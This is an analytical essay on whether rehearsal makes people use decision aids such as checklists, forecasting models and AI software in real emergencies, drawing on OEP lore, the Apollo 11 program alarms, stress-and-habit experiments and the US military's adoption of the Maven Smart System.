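# Rehearsal and the use of decision aids in real crises

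## Decision aids, exercises and the claim that joins them

A decision aid is anything that people consult to help them make a decision, such as a laminated checklist in an operating room, a flood forecast, a computer model of an epidemic or an AI assistant that drafts options for a minister. Organisations build or buy many such aids for emergencies, and emergency managers have long complained that the aids then go unused. *Architecture for an Emergency Lane on the NII*, a white paper from the mid-1990s, gives an example from the Northridge earthquake, which struck Los Angeles in January 1994. It reports that observers of the recovery often remarked that they had never seen "so many computers lining the walls with no one using the information". The remark illustrates the complaint, but it is hearsay, with no count of the computers or of the people who ignored them. The paper also had an interest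 in the problem, since it set out a disaster information network designed by the National Institute for Urban Search and Rescue, an American body that was promoting its own system.

A common explanation for why decision aids go unused in a crisis is lack of practice. On this view, people under pressure fall back on what they have done before, so they don't use a tool they have never practised with. The proposed remedy is rehearsal, meaning hands-on practice with a tool or procedure in an imagined crisis. Lectures and emailed user guides do not count as rehearsal.

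The explanation has recently begun to matter for a new kind of decision aid, epistemic AI tools, which are AI systems meant to help people find out what is true or likely, for example by forecasting, checking claims or comparing options. Some people hope that leaders would consult these tools during an AI takeoff, a period in which AI abilities grow very fast, partly because AI does the research that improves AI. The tools leave more work to the user than a checklist does. A nurse with a checklist has to find the right page and follow it, while a minister who receives a forecast of 30% has to judge how far to believe it and what to do about it. Practice with a forecasting tool therefore has to include practice in disregarding it.

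### What people do in an exercise

The term "exercise" covers many activities, and in some of them nobody handles a tool. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. According to the *HSEEP Manual* (2020), FEMA's exercise doctrine, a discussion-based exercise consists of presentation, facilitation and discussion, while an operations-based exercise includes every operation between its declared start and end. *Exercise Types*, a chart from the Connecticut hospital network Yale New Haven Health, has a column for what players do, which comes closest to showing whether they handle the actual tools or only talk about them.

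A drill is repeated practice of one procedure. FEMA describes drills as supervised activities, usually within a single organisation, and lists training on new equipment among their common purposes. Participants use the real tool. Yale New Haven Health describes their action as "actual" and says drills usually last two to four hours. FEMA says that clear procedures must exist, and staff must know them, before the drill begins. A drill therefore suits a finished checklist better than software that is still changing.

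A simulation is practice in a realistic mock-up of the workplace, such as a cockpit or an operating room. American exercise doctrine has no type of that name. The nearest is the functional exercise, in which managers work in real time through a scripted list of events, controllers feed in developments from outside, and the trucks and crews usually stay where they are. Yale New Haven Health accordingly counts the command staff's actions as actual and other resources as simulated. Participants in a simulation normally handle whatever belongs to the room, which includes the decision aid if the designers remembered to put it there. (A full-scale exercise goes further and sends people and equipment to a site.)

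A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles talk through an unfolding scenario. In a basic tabletop, the scenario stays fixed and the group works down a list of problems. In more advanced versions, as FEMA explains, a facilitator changes the story with written messages, simulated telephone calls or video. Yale New Haven Health describes the players' action as "nominal". For example, a participant may say that she would consult the flood model, and the discussion moves on without anyone opening it. An ordinary tabletop therefore rehearses roles and plans but not the use of the tool. Organisers can, however, require the group to run the model before it decides, which makes the tabletop a rehearsal of that model.

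A wargame is an exercise in which opposing players make choices that change what happens next. The analyst Peter Perla's definition, quoted in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, excludes the activities of actual military forces, and players' decisions both shape the sequence of events and respond to it. NATO's wargaming handbook also starts from players who make decisions, and adds feedback and the friction that the game's mechanics introduce. The opponent does not have to be an army. In *Emergency Planning as a Continuous Game*, Turoff, Chumer and Hiltz (2006) proposed that one team play "mother nature" in a hurricane or earthquake and choose which districts flood and which roads close.

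Yale New Haven Health also rates the players' action in games as nominal, because the forces and vehicles are imaginary. But the players make real decisions, and they can use the same decision aid in a wargame as in the office. In the game that Turoff, Chumer and Hiltz were developing, the teams worked through a commercial conferencing system, so they used a real tool throughout an invented disaster. In most wargames, players talk, write orders and move pieces, and they use a working forecasting system only if the organisers provide one.

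### The lore of the Office of Emergency Preparedness

A very strong version of the claim about practice goes back to the Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP), which was part of the Executive Office of the US President until 1973. The OEP regularly dealt with transport strikes, commodity shortages and natural disasters, and once the government had declared an emergency, it could take command of any federal resource, including the military. Murray Turoff, a computer scientist who designed information systems there, listed the agency's lore about three decades later in *Past and Future Emergency Response Information Systems*. The first maxim is that an emergency system which people have not used regularly beforehand "will never be of use in an actual emergency".

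Turoff presented the list as an attempt to formulate the agency's philosophy, and he gave no cases or figures to support the maxim. It rests on the judgment of experienced people, some of whom had served since the Second World War. Other items on the list supply a reason for it. Turoff wrote that people in an emergency work 14 to 18 hours a day and have neither time nor tolerance for anything unrelated to the crisis. That would presumably include learning an unfamiliar program.

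The same list raises a difficulty with relying on exercises alone. Turoff held that nobody can predict exactly who will be doing what once a crisis has begun, or prescribe who will fill a role at a given moment. An agency may train all six people on its duty roster and still have someone untrained step into the role.

The maxim entered system design through Turoff, Chumer and colleagues (2004), in *The Design of a Dynamic Emergency Response Management Information System (DERMIS)*. They derived nine design premises from experience with EMISARI, a crisis communication system that began at the OEP, and added five concepts from the research literature. Their premise on training and simulation contains a milder form of the maxim. Van Den Eede, Muhren and colleagues (2006), in *IS Capability for Incident Management and the DERMIS Design Premises*, summarise it as saying that giving an emergency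 system functions people can use every day works much better than isolated training sessions, and that daily use removes part of the need for training. Bartel Van de Walle co-wrote both papers. Sophronides, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2017), in *A Common Operational Picture in Support of Situational Awareness*, again listed the premise among the requirements for an emergency response system. This repetition shows that designers found the idea credible, but it adds no evidence for what the OEP's veterans believed, because a premise is assumed at the start of a design.

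"Regular use" can mean regular exercises or regular work, and the two readings lead to different advice. Turoff leaned towards work, suggesting that staff learn an emergency system by using it to report exceptional events in everyday operations, and that organisations treat small crises, such as delays and cost overruns, as training. Gallaudet University's *Important to Remember That Emergency Use Must Be Like Normal Use*, a 2005 conference slide about emergency telephone calls, takes this idea further. It argues that people should be able to call for help from the phones they use every day, because an emergency is no time to learn a special mode of operation. This approach leaves the preparation to the designer, so users do not need to rehearse. The Northridge white paper, by contrast, recommended simulations in exercises and demonstrations, arguing that emergency managers distrust new technology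 and cannot safely try it while lives are at stake.

Some decision aids, such as a checklist for a rare reaction to an anaesthetic, have no everyday use, so a hospital that wants its staff to have handled them must arrange an exercise. Staff can use others, such as a messaging system or a general AI assistant, in their routine work.

### What counts as use

Testing the claim requires measuring the use rate, which is the share of real crises suited to an aid in which people used the aid.

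Use rate = (suitable crises in which people used the aid) ÷ (all crises that the aid suited)

A hypothetical hospital keeps an emergency manual, a set of crisis checklists, in every operating room. In one year it has 50 operating-room crises. The manual covers the problem in 40 of them, and teams open it in 10 of those 40, so the use rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 10 crises because the manual could not have helped with problems it does not cover.

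Neither number is easy to get. Somebody has to go through the records, judge which crises the manual suited, including those in which nobody thought of it, and decide whether a glance at the index counts as use. For a tool built for a head of government, suitable crises may come once in ten years, and a rate calculated from one or two cases means little. In government it also matters whose use is counted. Staff may run a forecasting model all night without the result ever reaching the principal, the person with authority to decide, such as a minister or chief executive. The model then went unused in the decision, much as the computers at Northridge did.

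Surveying staff on whether they have ever used the aid gives a different figure, often a higher one, and that figure rises over time even when nothing improves. Suppose the invented hospital has 200 operating-room staff and six people attend each crisis. The ten crises with an open manual then involve up to 60 people, or 30% of the staff. After three such years, up to 180 people, or 90% of the staff, could truthfully say they had used the manual in a crisis, although the use rate had stayed at 25%.

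The use rate also does not measure whether the decisions were good. In two of the ten crises, the team may have opened the wrong page and followed it, and those two would still count towards the rate. In most of the 30 crises without the manual, the team may have given the right treatment from memory. Overreliance, also called automation bias, means following an aid when it is wrong or failing to check it. Practice could in principle raise both the use rate and overreliance, which is a reason to measure both.

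### How strong a claim

People who say a tool needs rehearsal may mean any of three things, each of which takes different evidence to disprove.

They may mean that rehearsal is necessary, so that nobody will use the aid in a real crisis without it. One well-documented exception would refute this, such as a team that had never practised with an aid but consulted it in an emergency and acted on it. A team that knew the aid only from daily work would also refute it, but would not refute Turoff's maxim, since he counted daily work as regular use. The definition of rehearsal has to stay fixed, because if any earlier contact with the aid counts, such as reading a leaflet or hearing a colleague describe it, the claim becomes impossible to refute and rather empty.

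Turoff's own account contains a possible exception. In 1970 the OEP built a prototype for running Delphi studies by computer, which collect the judgements of a panel of experts in a structured way, and found that groups of 20 to 30 people could work with it. In 1971 the agency became responsible for a national freeze on wages and prices, and within one week it had modified the prototype into EMISARI. Over the next decade officials used the system in coal strikes, in shortages of petroleum, natural gas and chlorine, and in some of the more severe natural disasters, with 200 to 300 users around the country. Someone who believes rehearsal is necessary can reply that some of the staff already knew the prototype, and that a price freeze leaves time to learn a system, whereas an earthquake does not. Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken the claim from "never" to something like "not in the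 first hours".

A more modest claim is that rehearsal makes use more likely. No single case can refute this claim, so testing it requires comparing use rates. Suppose that in the invented hospital, teams that had rehearsed with the manual handled 20 of the 40 suitable crises and opened it in 7, while teams that had not rehearsed handled the other 20 and opened it in 3. The three uses without rehearsal are enough to refute the claim that rehearsal is necessary. The rates of 35% and 15% weakly support the more modest claim, since a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur about 27% of the time if the ten uses were spread at random among the 40 crises. Equal use rates over several hundred crises, in teams that were otherwise alike, would be strong evidence against it. Such teams would be hard to find, because the departments that rehearse may also be the ones whose senior doctors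 believe in checklists, and that enthusiasm alone could produce a difference in use.

The weakest version of the claim is that rehearsal is one of several ways a decision aid comes to be used in a crisis. The others are using it in daily work, adopting it during the crisis, and ordering someone to read the checklist aloud. This version is false only if rehearsal adds nothing or if none of the other routes works without it. A hospital or ministry with forty hours of staff time to allocate needs to know how much each route increases use, and for which kinds of tool, so this version gives it little guidance.

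Advocates of rehearsal hold that people under pressure use what they have practised, so an organisation must use a tool in drills, simulations, tabletop exercises or wargames before the crisis. Some opponents hold that people will use a tool if it is already part of their daily work, or if the crisis gives them enough reason to. Sceptics hold that exercises reassure organisations without preparing them. Turoff and colleagues partly shared this suspicion, writing that too many exercises looked like a "public showpiece" with few real surprises.

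## The case that people under pressure use what they have practised

Turoff attributed his maxim to exhaustion and lack of time. Advocates of rehearsal can explain it more fully, most clearly with an example of one person's experience over one night.

At two in the morning, the duty director of an imaginary flood agency sees from an upstream gauge that the river is rising much faster than forecast. She has ninety minutes to decide whether to evacuate a low-lying district. Eight months ago the agency bought a model that estimates, street by street, the chance that water will enter the houses. She attended an hour-long demonstration and has not used the model since. There are five points at which it could fail to influence her decision.

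The first is memory, because she may not think of the model at all. The best-known evidence on what comes to mind in an emergency is from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the US Army. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced fire commanders about unusual incidents that had demanded expertise. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first chief the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. The interviews supported him to a surprising degree. In fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points they examined, Klein and colleagues found signs that the commander had compared two or more options. In over 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and had taken the action typical of that kind. They called this account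 the recognition-primed decision model. Its central claim, in Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience can make a plausible option the first one a person considers.

If the model is right, a director who has managed thirty floods will recognise this one as a fast rise on soaked ground and think of the usual responses: call the police, open the sports hall, send the buses. Nothing about the situation would remind her of the software, because she didn't use it in any of those floods. A rehearsal would give her at least one flood in which she had used it. The evidence is limited because the commanders were describing their own thinking after the event, and people who act quickly may forget the alternatives they dismissed. The commanders had also gained their experience mostly at real fires, so the model supports regular work with a tool as much as it supports exercises.

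Even if she does remember, she still has to find the model, and the login is in an email from last spring. With three telephones ringing and no idea whether the search will take two minutes or twenty, she has good reason to give up. After a drill, she would know where the login is and how long the program takes to start.

Operating the model is harder. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, ask the reader to imagine adding numbers at a desk while a radio and a television play, somebody flicks the lights on and off, salespeople telephone, and every unit of error costs a dollar. Most adults have practised addition since childhood, but the director has to remember a procedure she has seen once. Remembering it takes attention that the telephones also demand, and a practised procedure would need much less.

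The model eventually gives a 35% chance of flooding in the streets nearest the river, and she has to decide how much to trust it. She knows how her own judgements have turned out, but she has never compared one of the model's forecasts with what the river then did, so ignoring the number may be sensible. Practice can give her that experience, but only if the exercise runs the model on past floods and shows where it was wrong, because an invented flood can't show whether the model is accurate.

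The remaining obstacle to using the model is social. If a director has five colleagues in the room and a police commander waiting on the line, opening the model means asking them all to wait, and it may suggest that she doesn't know what to do. When the whole team has practised this step, the request is routine and a junior officer can make it, but the others may still take it for hesitation if the director has practised alone.

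Suppose the director has an 80% chance of getting past each of the five obstacles, given that she has passed those before it. The chance that the model informs her decision is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An email reminding everybody that the model exists might make the first step certain, but that would raise the total only to 0.8⁴, or 41%. A drill that brought every step to 95% would raise it to 77%. These figures are invented, but they show why advocates want hands-on practice rather than reminders. A cheaper remedy could be to pay somebody to run the model in every flood and telephone the director with the result, which would spare her most of the steps.

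### Stress and habit in the laboratory

Another argument for rehearsal is that stress itself pushes people back onto old routines. Unlike the flood story, this argument depends on what stress does to the brain. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed action, which a person chooses for its result, from habit, which a familiar cue triggers regardless of the result. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can make a result less attractive and see whether the person stops working for it.

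Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, tested students in Bochum. Those in the stress group held one hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and a camera recorded them. The control group used warm water, with no one watching. Twenty minutes later, when the stress hormone cortisol was near its peak, the students began 225 rounds of choosing between two symbols on a screen. In some rounds the better symbol delivered a sip of chocolate milk half the time, and in others a sip of orange juice. The students then ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more, which made the matching drink less appealing. They then chose between the symbols again, this time without receiving either drink.

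The 31 unstressed students whose results counted stopped favouring the symbol for the drink they were tired of, while the 29 stressed students went on choosing it about as often as the symbol for the other drink. When asked afterwards which symbol had produced which drink, 58% of the unstressed students and 28% of the stressed ones got every answer right.

Those last figures complicate the result because the stress came before the learning, so the stressed students may have learned less about which actions led to which outcomes. Schwabe and Wolf acknowledged that they could not separate an effect on learning from an effect on later performance. Schwabe and Wolf (2010) therefore moved the ice water to after the learning and the meal, and again reported more habitual choices. This order is closer to that of a crisis, where training comes before the stress. In their review *Stress and multiple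 memory systems* (2013), they described the general pattern as a shift from "thinking" to "doing".

Later attempts to reproduce it have failed. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments with advice from Schwabe. They registered their plans in advance and analysed 80 people in one study and 95 in the other. Stress did not affect choices in either study. But the unstressed participants did not turn away from the spoiled drink either, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt, and the results do not clearly refute the original finding. Smeets and colleagues suspect the meal was the reason. In their first study, average hunger fell from 57 to 8 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall from 64 to 35 in the original, and people that full may have lost interest in both drinks.

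Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used a task that didn't involve food. Their 129 participants first learned which key turned the screen blue or orange for each kind of picture. Half then went through a stressful procedure, such as a mock job interview before a stony-faced jury. Next, everyone spent 784 trials learning to press a particular key for each picture, to win money or avoid losing it. When participants went back to producing colours, the trained key was sometimes the wrong one, and they were slower and made more errors in those trials. They had formed a habit, but stress didn't strengthen it, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by about five to one.

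Other results do suggest a shift towards habit under stress. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports that stressed participants adjusted their behaviour less when an outcome lost its value. Some experiments have found the shift only in people with poor working memory or a strong cortisol response. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that deliberate choices look like habits when experimenters fail to make an outcome properly unattractive. The evidence is too mixed to support a general law that people under stress revert to habit.

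Even if stress reliably made people fall back on trained actions, that would not be enough to support the case for rehearsal. The students in Bochum chose between symbols they had all seen dozens of times, and nobody had to choose between a practised tool and an unpractised one. The stressed students persisted with a trained action after it had stopped being worthwhile, which sounds more like a warning about overreliance than a reason to hold more drills.

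### Training people and building displays

Research on training is more directly relevant to whether people can use practised skills under pressure. In stress exposure training, trainees usually learn how stress is likely to affect them, practise coping skills, and then perform the task while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure or other strains. The reasoning is that a skill learned in a quiet classroom may fail in a noisy control room, so some practice should take place under strain.

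No instructor can reproduce every emergency, so training has to carry over to conditions that trainees have not met. In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas trained people with one type of stressor and one task, then changed the stressor and the task, and found that the benefit persisted. The dissertation *Stress effects on transfer from virtual environment flight training* reports that stress training in a flight simulator helped people when they later faced an unfamiliar stressor in the real world. In *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*, Johnston and Patton followed US Army squads through three days of such training and saw signs that the squads recovered from anxiety and hostility after the scenarios. These studies measured task performance, physiological responses, moods and attitudes. They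 support the view that people can learn to work under pressure, but none measured how often trainees used an optional decision aid.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking military aircraft. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the US Navy's programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to this disaster and to the earlier attack on the frigate USS Stark. The programme covered both training and equipment. McCarthy and colleagues describe an interactive, self-paced training system that taught facts and procedures when budget cuts were moving more training onto ships.

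*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display for officers in a ship's combat information centre. Baseline tests had indicated that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly, so the designers built the display around how officers were thought to reason, including by recognising familiar patterns, as Klein had described.

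By the programme's own account, its first seven years showed that training and decision support each improved the performance of combat teams, and researchers then studied the two together. The separate gains are slight evidence against the strongest claims for rehearsal, because they suggest that a display which fits the way people already think can help without matching training. But a display already running in front of an officer avoids most of the flood director's obstacles, because nobody has to remember it, find it or ask permission to switch it on.

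### The Apollo 11 program alarms

The first Moon landing, in July 1969, is probably the best case for rehearsal, because the participants left detailed accounts of the practice, the decision aid and the emergency. Gene Kranz, the flight director for the descent, told NASA interviewers in 1999 that his team had only about 40 hours of training for the landing. Dick Koos, the simulation supervisor, sat in on planning meetings with his staff, noted which disagreements the controllers hadn't settled, and wrote simulated failures to test them. For a couple of weeks in the last month, the team either waited too long and crashed in simulations or aborted when it didn't have to.

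The final runs were normally meant to build confidence, but Koos set off a series of program alarms, numbered codes that the lunar module's computer used to report trouble. The controllers had never seen or studied them. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, decided that the landing had to stop, and the team aborted. In the debriefing, Koos told them that instead of aborting, they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the thrusters still worked, and ignored the alarms if they found nothing else wrong.

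Kranz recalled that the controllers told Koos he was "full of baloney". Kranz still ordered Bales to write rules for program alarms, however long it took. Bales called late that night to say Koos was right, and the team added a day of simulations with various combinations of alarms. The crew of Apollo 11 had already left, so another crew took part.

Bales gave the job of listing the alarms to Jack Garman, a young engineer who supported him. In Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman*, Garman recalled Kranz's instruction to write down every computer alarm that could possibly occur. He showed the result in a 2005 conference talk, *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*. It was a very simple decision aid, a pencilled checklist that lay under the Plexiglas on his console during the landing.

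NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal* records what followed. At about 33,500 feet, Neil Armstrong reported a program alarm, and four seconds later he gave its number, 1202. Twelve seconds after that, he asked Houston for a reading on it. Charlie Duke, who spoke to the crew for mission control, began his answer 27 seconds after the first report: "We're Go on that alarm." The computer was receiving so much data about the direction of a radar that the landing did not need that it could not finish all its work. Its programmers had given such data a low priority, so it continued the calculations that mattered. It overloaded five times during the descent, and the landing continued each time.

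The people who faced the 1202 alarm had prepared differently. Michael Collins, orbiting above in the command module, remembered his checklist and knew how to use it. In the account that The History Place reproduces, he pulled it out and began to thumb through it, but Houston answered before he could find 1202. Buzz Aldrin, who handled systems in the lander, said later that nobody had told him about the work on alarms and that he was "very much in the dark". The controllers had rehearsed, and they supplied the answer. Rehearsal had also settled who would speak to whom, so a support engineer's judgement could reach the crew through Bales, Kranz and Duke in seconds.

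How much the list itself mattered is harder to establish. Garman had it in front of him, but according to Hack the Moon he had also memorised what every code meant, so he may not have needed to look at it. If he did not, the landing is evidence that studying for an emergency works, but it is weak evidence about whether people consult aids during one. Garman's team also had the study, the sheet and the extra day of practice together, so their effects cannot be separated.

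The accounts differ on details. NASA's journal, drawing on Kranz's memoir, gives the simulated alarm as 1201, while Garman, in History Answers' *By jove, we actually did it*, remembered it as 1202. This difference matters less because both codes meant an overload and called for the same response. Garman's 2005 notes place the simulation a few weeks before the flight, but he said a few months in a 2001 interview quoted in the obituary *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*.

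Armstrong's remarks after the flight fit the theory less well. He said that in simulations the crew were usually "spring-loaded to the abort position", but in the real flight they were spring-loaded to land. Aldrin agreed that a trainee tries to give the response the instructor wants, while on a mission he wants to get the job done. Under real pressure, the two astronauts were less inclined to abort than they had been in practice, because they badly wanted to land. If the controllers had still believed that a program alarm required an abort, that eagerness might have been dangerous.

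### From pressing a key to asking for advice

The habits in the laboratory were single responses to a picture or symbol. Consulting an analyst or an AI assistant is more deliberate. The person has to notice that something is uncertain, frame a question, wait, weigh the answer and perhaps reject it. Practice could make only part of that automatic. A duty officer can learn to call the forecasting desk whenever a gauge passes a certain mark, much as Armstrong asked Houston about an unfamiliar code. But the officer will still have to work out each time what to ask and whether the reply makes sense.

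Garman's list worked so quickly because the engineers had considered each alarm beforehand, when they had time to think. On the day, somebody only had to look up the alarm's number to find the decision. A forecasting system or an AI assistant, by contrast, is most useful for questions nobody has answered in advance.

The number of repetitions also differs enormously. Zwosta and colleagues gave their participants 98 trials with each picture. When people could afterwards press whichever key they liked, they chose the right-hand one 70% of the time if they had trained with it and 64% if they had trained with the left. Six percentage points is a small effect for so much practice. A minister who attends one tabletop exercise a year will not acquire a habit in this sense. At most, the exercise provides an experience that helps the minister recognise a similar situation later, which is Klein's mechanism,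 but a fire commander builds up far more such experiences over a career.

Stress may not prevent people from deliberating. In experiments by Zwosta and colleagues, stressed participants chose actions based on their results as accurately as unstressed participants did. But they were healthy adults aged 18 to 30 under brief strain, and an official on the third night of a crisis may do worse. If prolonged stress does impair deliberation, even people who have rehearsed may struggle to use a forecast, because weighing it requires deliberation.

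It is also uncertain whether practice in one setting carries over to another. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) write that researchers agree little on when skills generalise beyond the context in which people learned them, partly because researchers define "context" inconsistently. It might mean the room, the task or the type of stress. A flood director who has practised with her model in a storm scenario could probably use it in another storm, but neither the laboratory evidence nor the Apollo case can show whether she would think of it when a dam cracks.

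The habit experiments are therefore the weakest support for rehearsal, but the case does not depend on them. An official who has forgotten the login cannot open the model, whether or not her cortisol is high. The practical obstacles of memory, search, skill, trust and standing are enough to make it likely that practice increases use, at least for a tool that people rarely use in ordinary work. Measuring the size of the increase requires counts from real emergencies, like those some hospitals have made.

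## The case for daily use and for adopting tools during the crisis

People who favour daily use argue that staff in a crisis turn to the tools they used recently, so an organisation should put its effort into routine use rather than exercises. The flood director who couldn't find her login would have had less trouble if she had opened the model every morning to check ordinary river levels. She would have remembered that it existed and seen its forecasts turn out right or wrong on hundreds of quiet days, without anyone having to arrange a drill.

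Joseph Cahill, a former emergency planner in Westchester County, New York, argued in DomPrep, a publication for emergency managers, that staff should ideally do the same tasks with the same tools in an emergency as on any other day. He wrote that people who feel overwhelmed could then fall back on familiar work. His main example is the delivery of medical supplies from the national stockpile. A state could design a special inventory system, or it could send the crates to the warehouse that already handles its paper, where the staff know the forms and somebody can drive the forklift. Cahill expected the warehouse staff to need little or no special training. His argument is most convincing when a crisis consists of ordinary tasks in larger numbers.

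Other critics of rehearsal expect officials to learn new tools when a crisis makes them necessary. In normal times, an official who spends an afternoon learning a new program gets no obvious reward. In a crisis the reward may be large and immediate, superiors waive rules, and people who understand the software drop their other work to help. Under this kind of pressure, the Office of Emergency Preparedness converted its Delphi prototype into EMISARI within a week. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a similar case from Afghanistan. In 2011 Drew Cukor, a Marine officer, helped introduce a data system made by Palantir. By his account, it was immediately popular and had 250 users within eight weeks.

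Cukor later ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. The software that grew out of it has been used in years of exercises, in routine office work and in a large war, so advocates of rehearsal, daily use and adoption under pressure can all cite it.

### From a basement tabletop to everyday work

The Maven Smart System is software that combines data and AI to support military commanders. It puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. AI models label what they detect, and people review the labels. The software can also compare possible responses and carry a proposal from one stage of a decision to the next.

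Project Maven's early history suggests that people won't use a tool just because they need one. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of that year. The team met the deadline by giving special operators in Somalia software to identify objects in drone footage. The operators found it useless and disconnected it, which seems to have been sensible. Kraus reports that a contractor worked with them until the software sometimes helped, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

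In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began the Scarlet Dragon exercise series. It started as a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. Later rounds began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets, so participants worked with the real software throughout.

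In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reconstructs the series of exercises from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and from a visit to one exercise in June 2023. Engineers from the software companies sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. The companies worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so they quickly learned whether their changes had worked. Early on, one soldier said bluntly that AI for artillery didn't work. Probasco reports that soldiers overcame such doubts with experience, and that operators later switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

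She also writes that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated American targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The corps was in an exercise rather than a war, so the comparison probably overstates how much the software helps.

The Scarlet Dragon exercises gave soldiers the practice that advocates of rehearsal have in mind, but they also changed the tool, Maven. Most of the people who now use Maven almost certainly never attended these exercises. If they find it easy to use, that is partly because soldiers at Fort Bragg spent years reporting its problems to engineers. An exercise can therefore increase the use of a decision aid among people who never rehearsed with it.

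The corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and used Maven to pass information to Ukrainian forces. Kraus considers this arguably the software's breakthrough. But despite two years of exercises, the corps still had technical difficulties to resolve first, and it was not passing information frequently until May.

Maven's next large user was Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East. General Erik Kurilla led the 18th Airborne Corps in 2020, when it received a directive to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps" (MeriTalk, 2024). He then took over Central Command, whose spokesman said he had brought his priorities on data and AI with him (DefenseScoop, *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon*). The command was the main participant in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in early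 2023, and at about the same time it started its own series, Digital Falcon Oasis.

CENTCOM at first argued for rehearsal. Its officials described exercises in December 2022 as sprints, in which staff would try a technology, improve it for 90 days and try it again. The command argued in Breaking Defense (2023) that the military's move to digital warfare "will not happen without practice".

By October 2023, CENTCOM officials were putting more weight on everyday work. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, and Brigadier General John Cogbill described that year's latest exercise in Defense One's *‘Everything you see is live’ as CENTCOM shifts to digital tools* (2023). When audience members asked about the next exercise, the staff briefing them replied that they already used the tools every day and would start the next updates on Monday. Moore and Cogbill stressed that the command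 had connected more than 150 live data feeds. Without live data, they wrote, operators would be slow to adopt the tools and "quick to abandon them in a crisis".

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Central Command had a regional crisis to manage. Moore said a year later, in DefenseScoop's *What’s next for Centcom’s Digital Falcon Oasis experiment series*, that use of the targeting tools, which her team had spent a lot of time on, "literally doubled overnight". Engineers had to rework the computing behind them to handle the load. Staff rejected some other tools as not ready for real operations.

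Advocates of rehearsal can reasonably cite this episode, since the command had held about three rounds of exercises by then, and so can people who favour daily use, because some staff already used the tools in their jobs. If the number of users doubled overnight, about half of them had not been using the tools the day before, which fits the idea that need drives adoption. Some of these new users may have used the tools in an exercise, but Moore did not say how many. Neither the exercises nor routine work had prepared the computers for that many people at once.

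By the time of that interview, Moore's team was logging in to the same software each morning for its ordinary work. She doubted that "exercise" was still the right word for the series.

### The Iran war and the hundred thousand users

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, Central Command's staff had worked with these tools for about three years. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data system had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the capabilities "did not emerge overnight" and credited years of work in which engineers sat with the people who would use the software.

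James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the war more of the credit. In Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, he says that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026, that the war then began, and that by September the number was over 100,000. But the number had been rising quickly before the war. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a claim by Palantir that the total had doubled every six months for over two years. If that pace had simply continued, the totals would have been:

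January 2026: 20,000 × 2^(8/6) ≈ 50,000

September 2026: 50,000 × 2^(8/6) ≈ 126,000

The first result matches Mazol's figure for January, and the second is also "over 100,000". The count is therefore no evidence that the war sped up adoption, although the war may have prevented a slowdown. Other official numbers are hard to reconcile with this count. In mid-May, after eleven weeks of war, Stanley still put the total at over 50,000, and he reported a fourfold increase in users without saying when the increase had started.

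The total number of users does not show how often staff used Maven when they had the chance, and nobody has published the number of decisions in which they could have consulted it and did not. Stanley said the software served decision-makers from deployed operators up to the President, but did not say how often any of them looked at it.

Many soldiers received Maven before the Army had a standard way to teach it. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the official leading the training plan says the Army was fielding the software so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. Instructors were still developing an eight-hour course for operators, and a week of instruction for the trainers ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began. The soldiers who received Maven were not necessarily the people who ran the campaign,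 but tens of thousands of users evidently started using it without waiting for a course.

### Exercises, orders, commanders and habit

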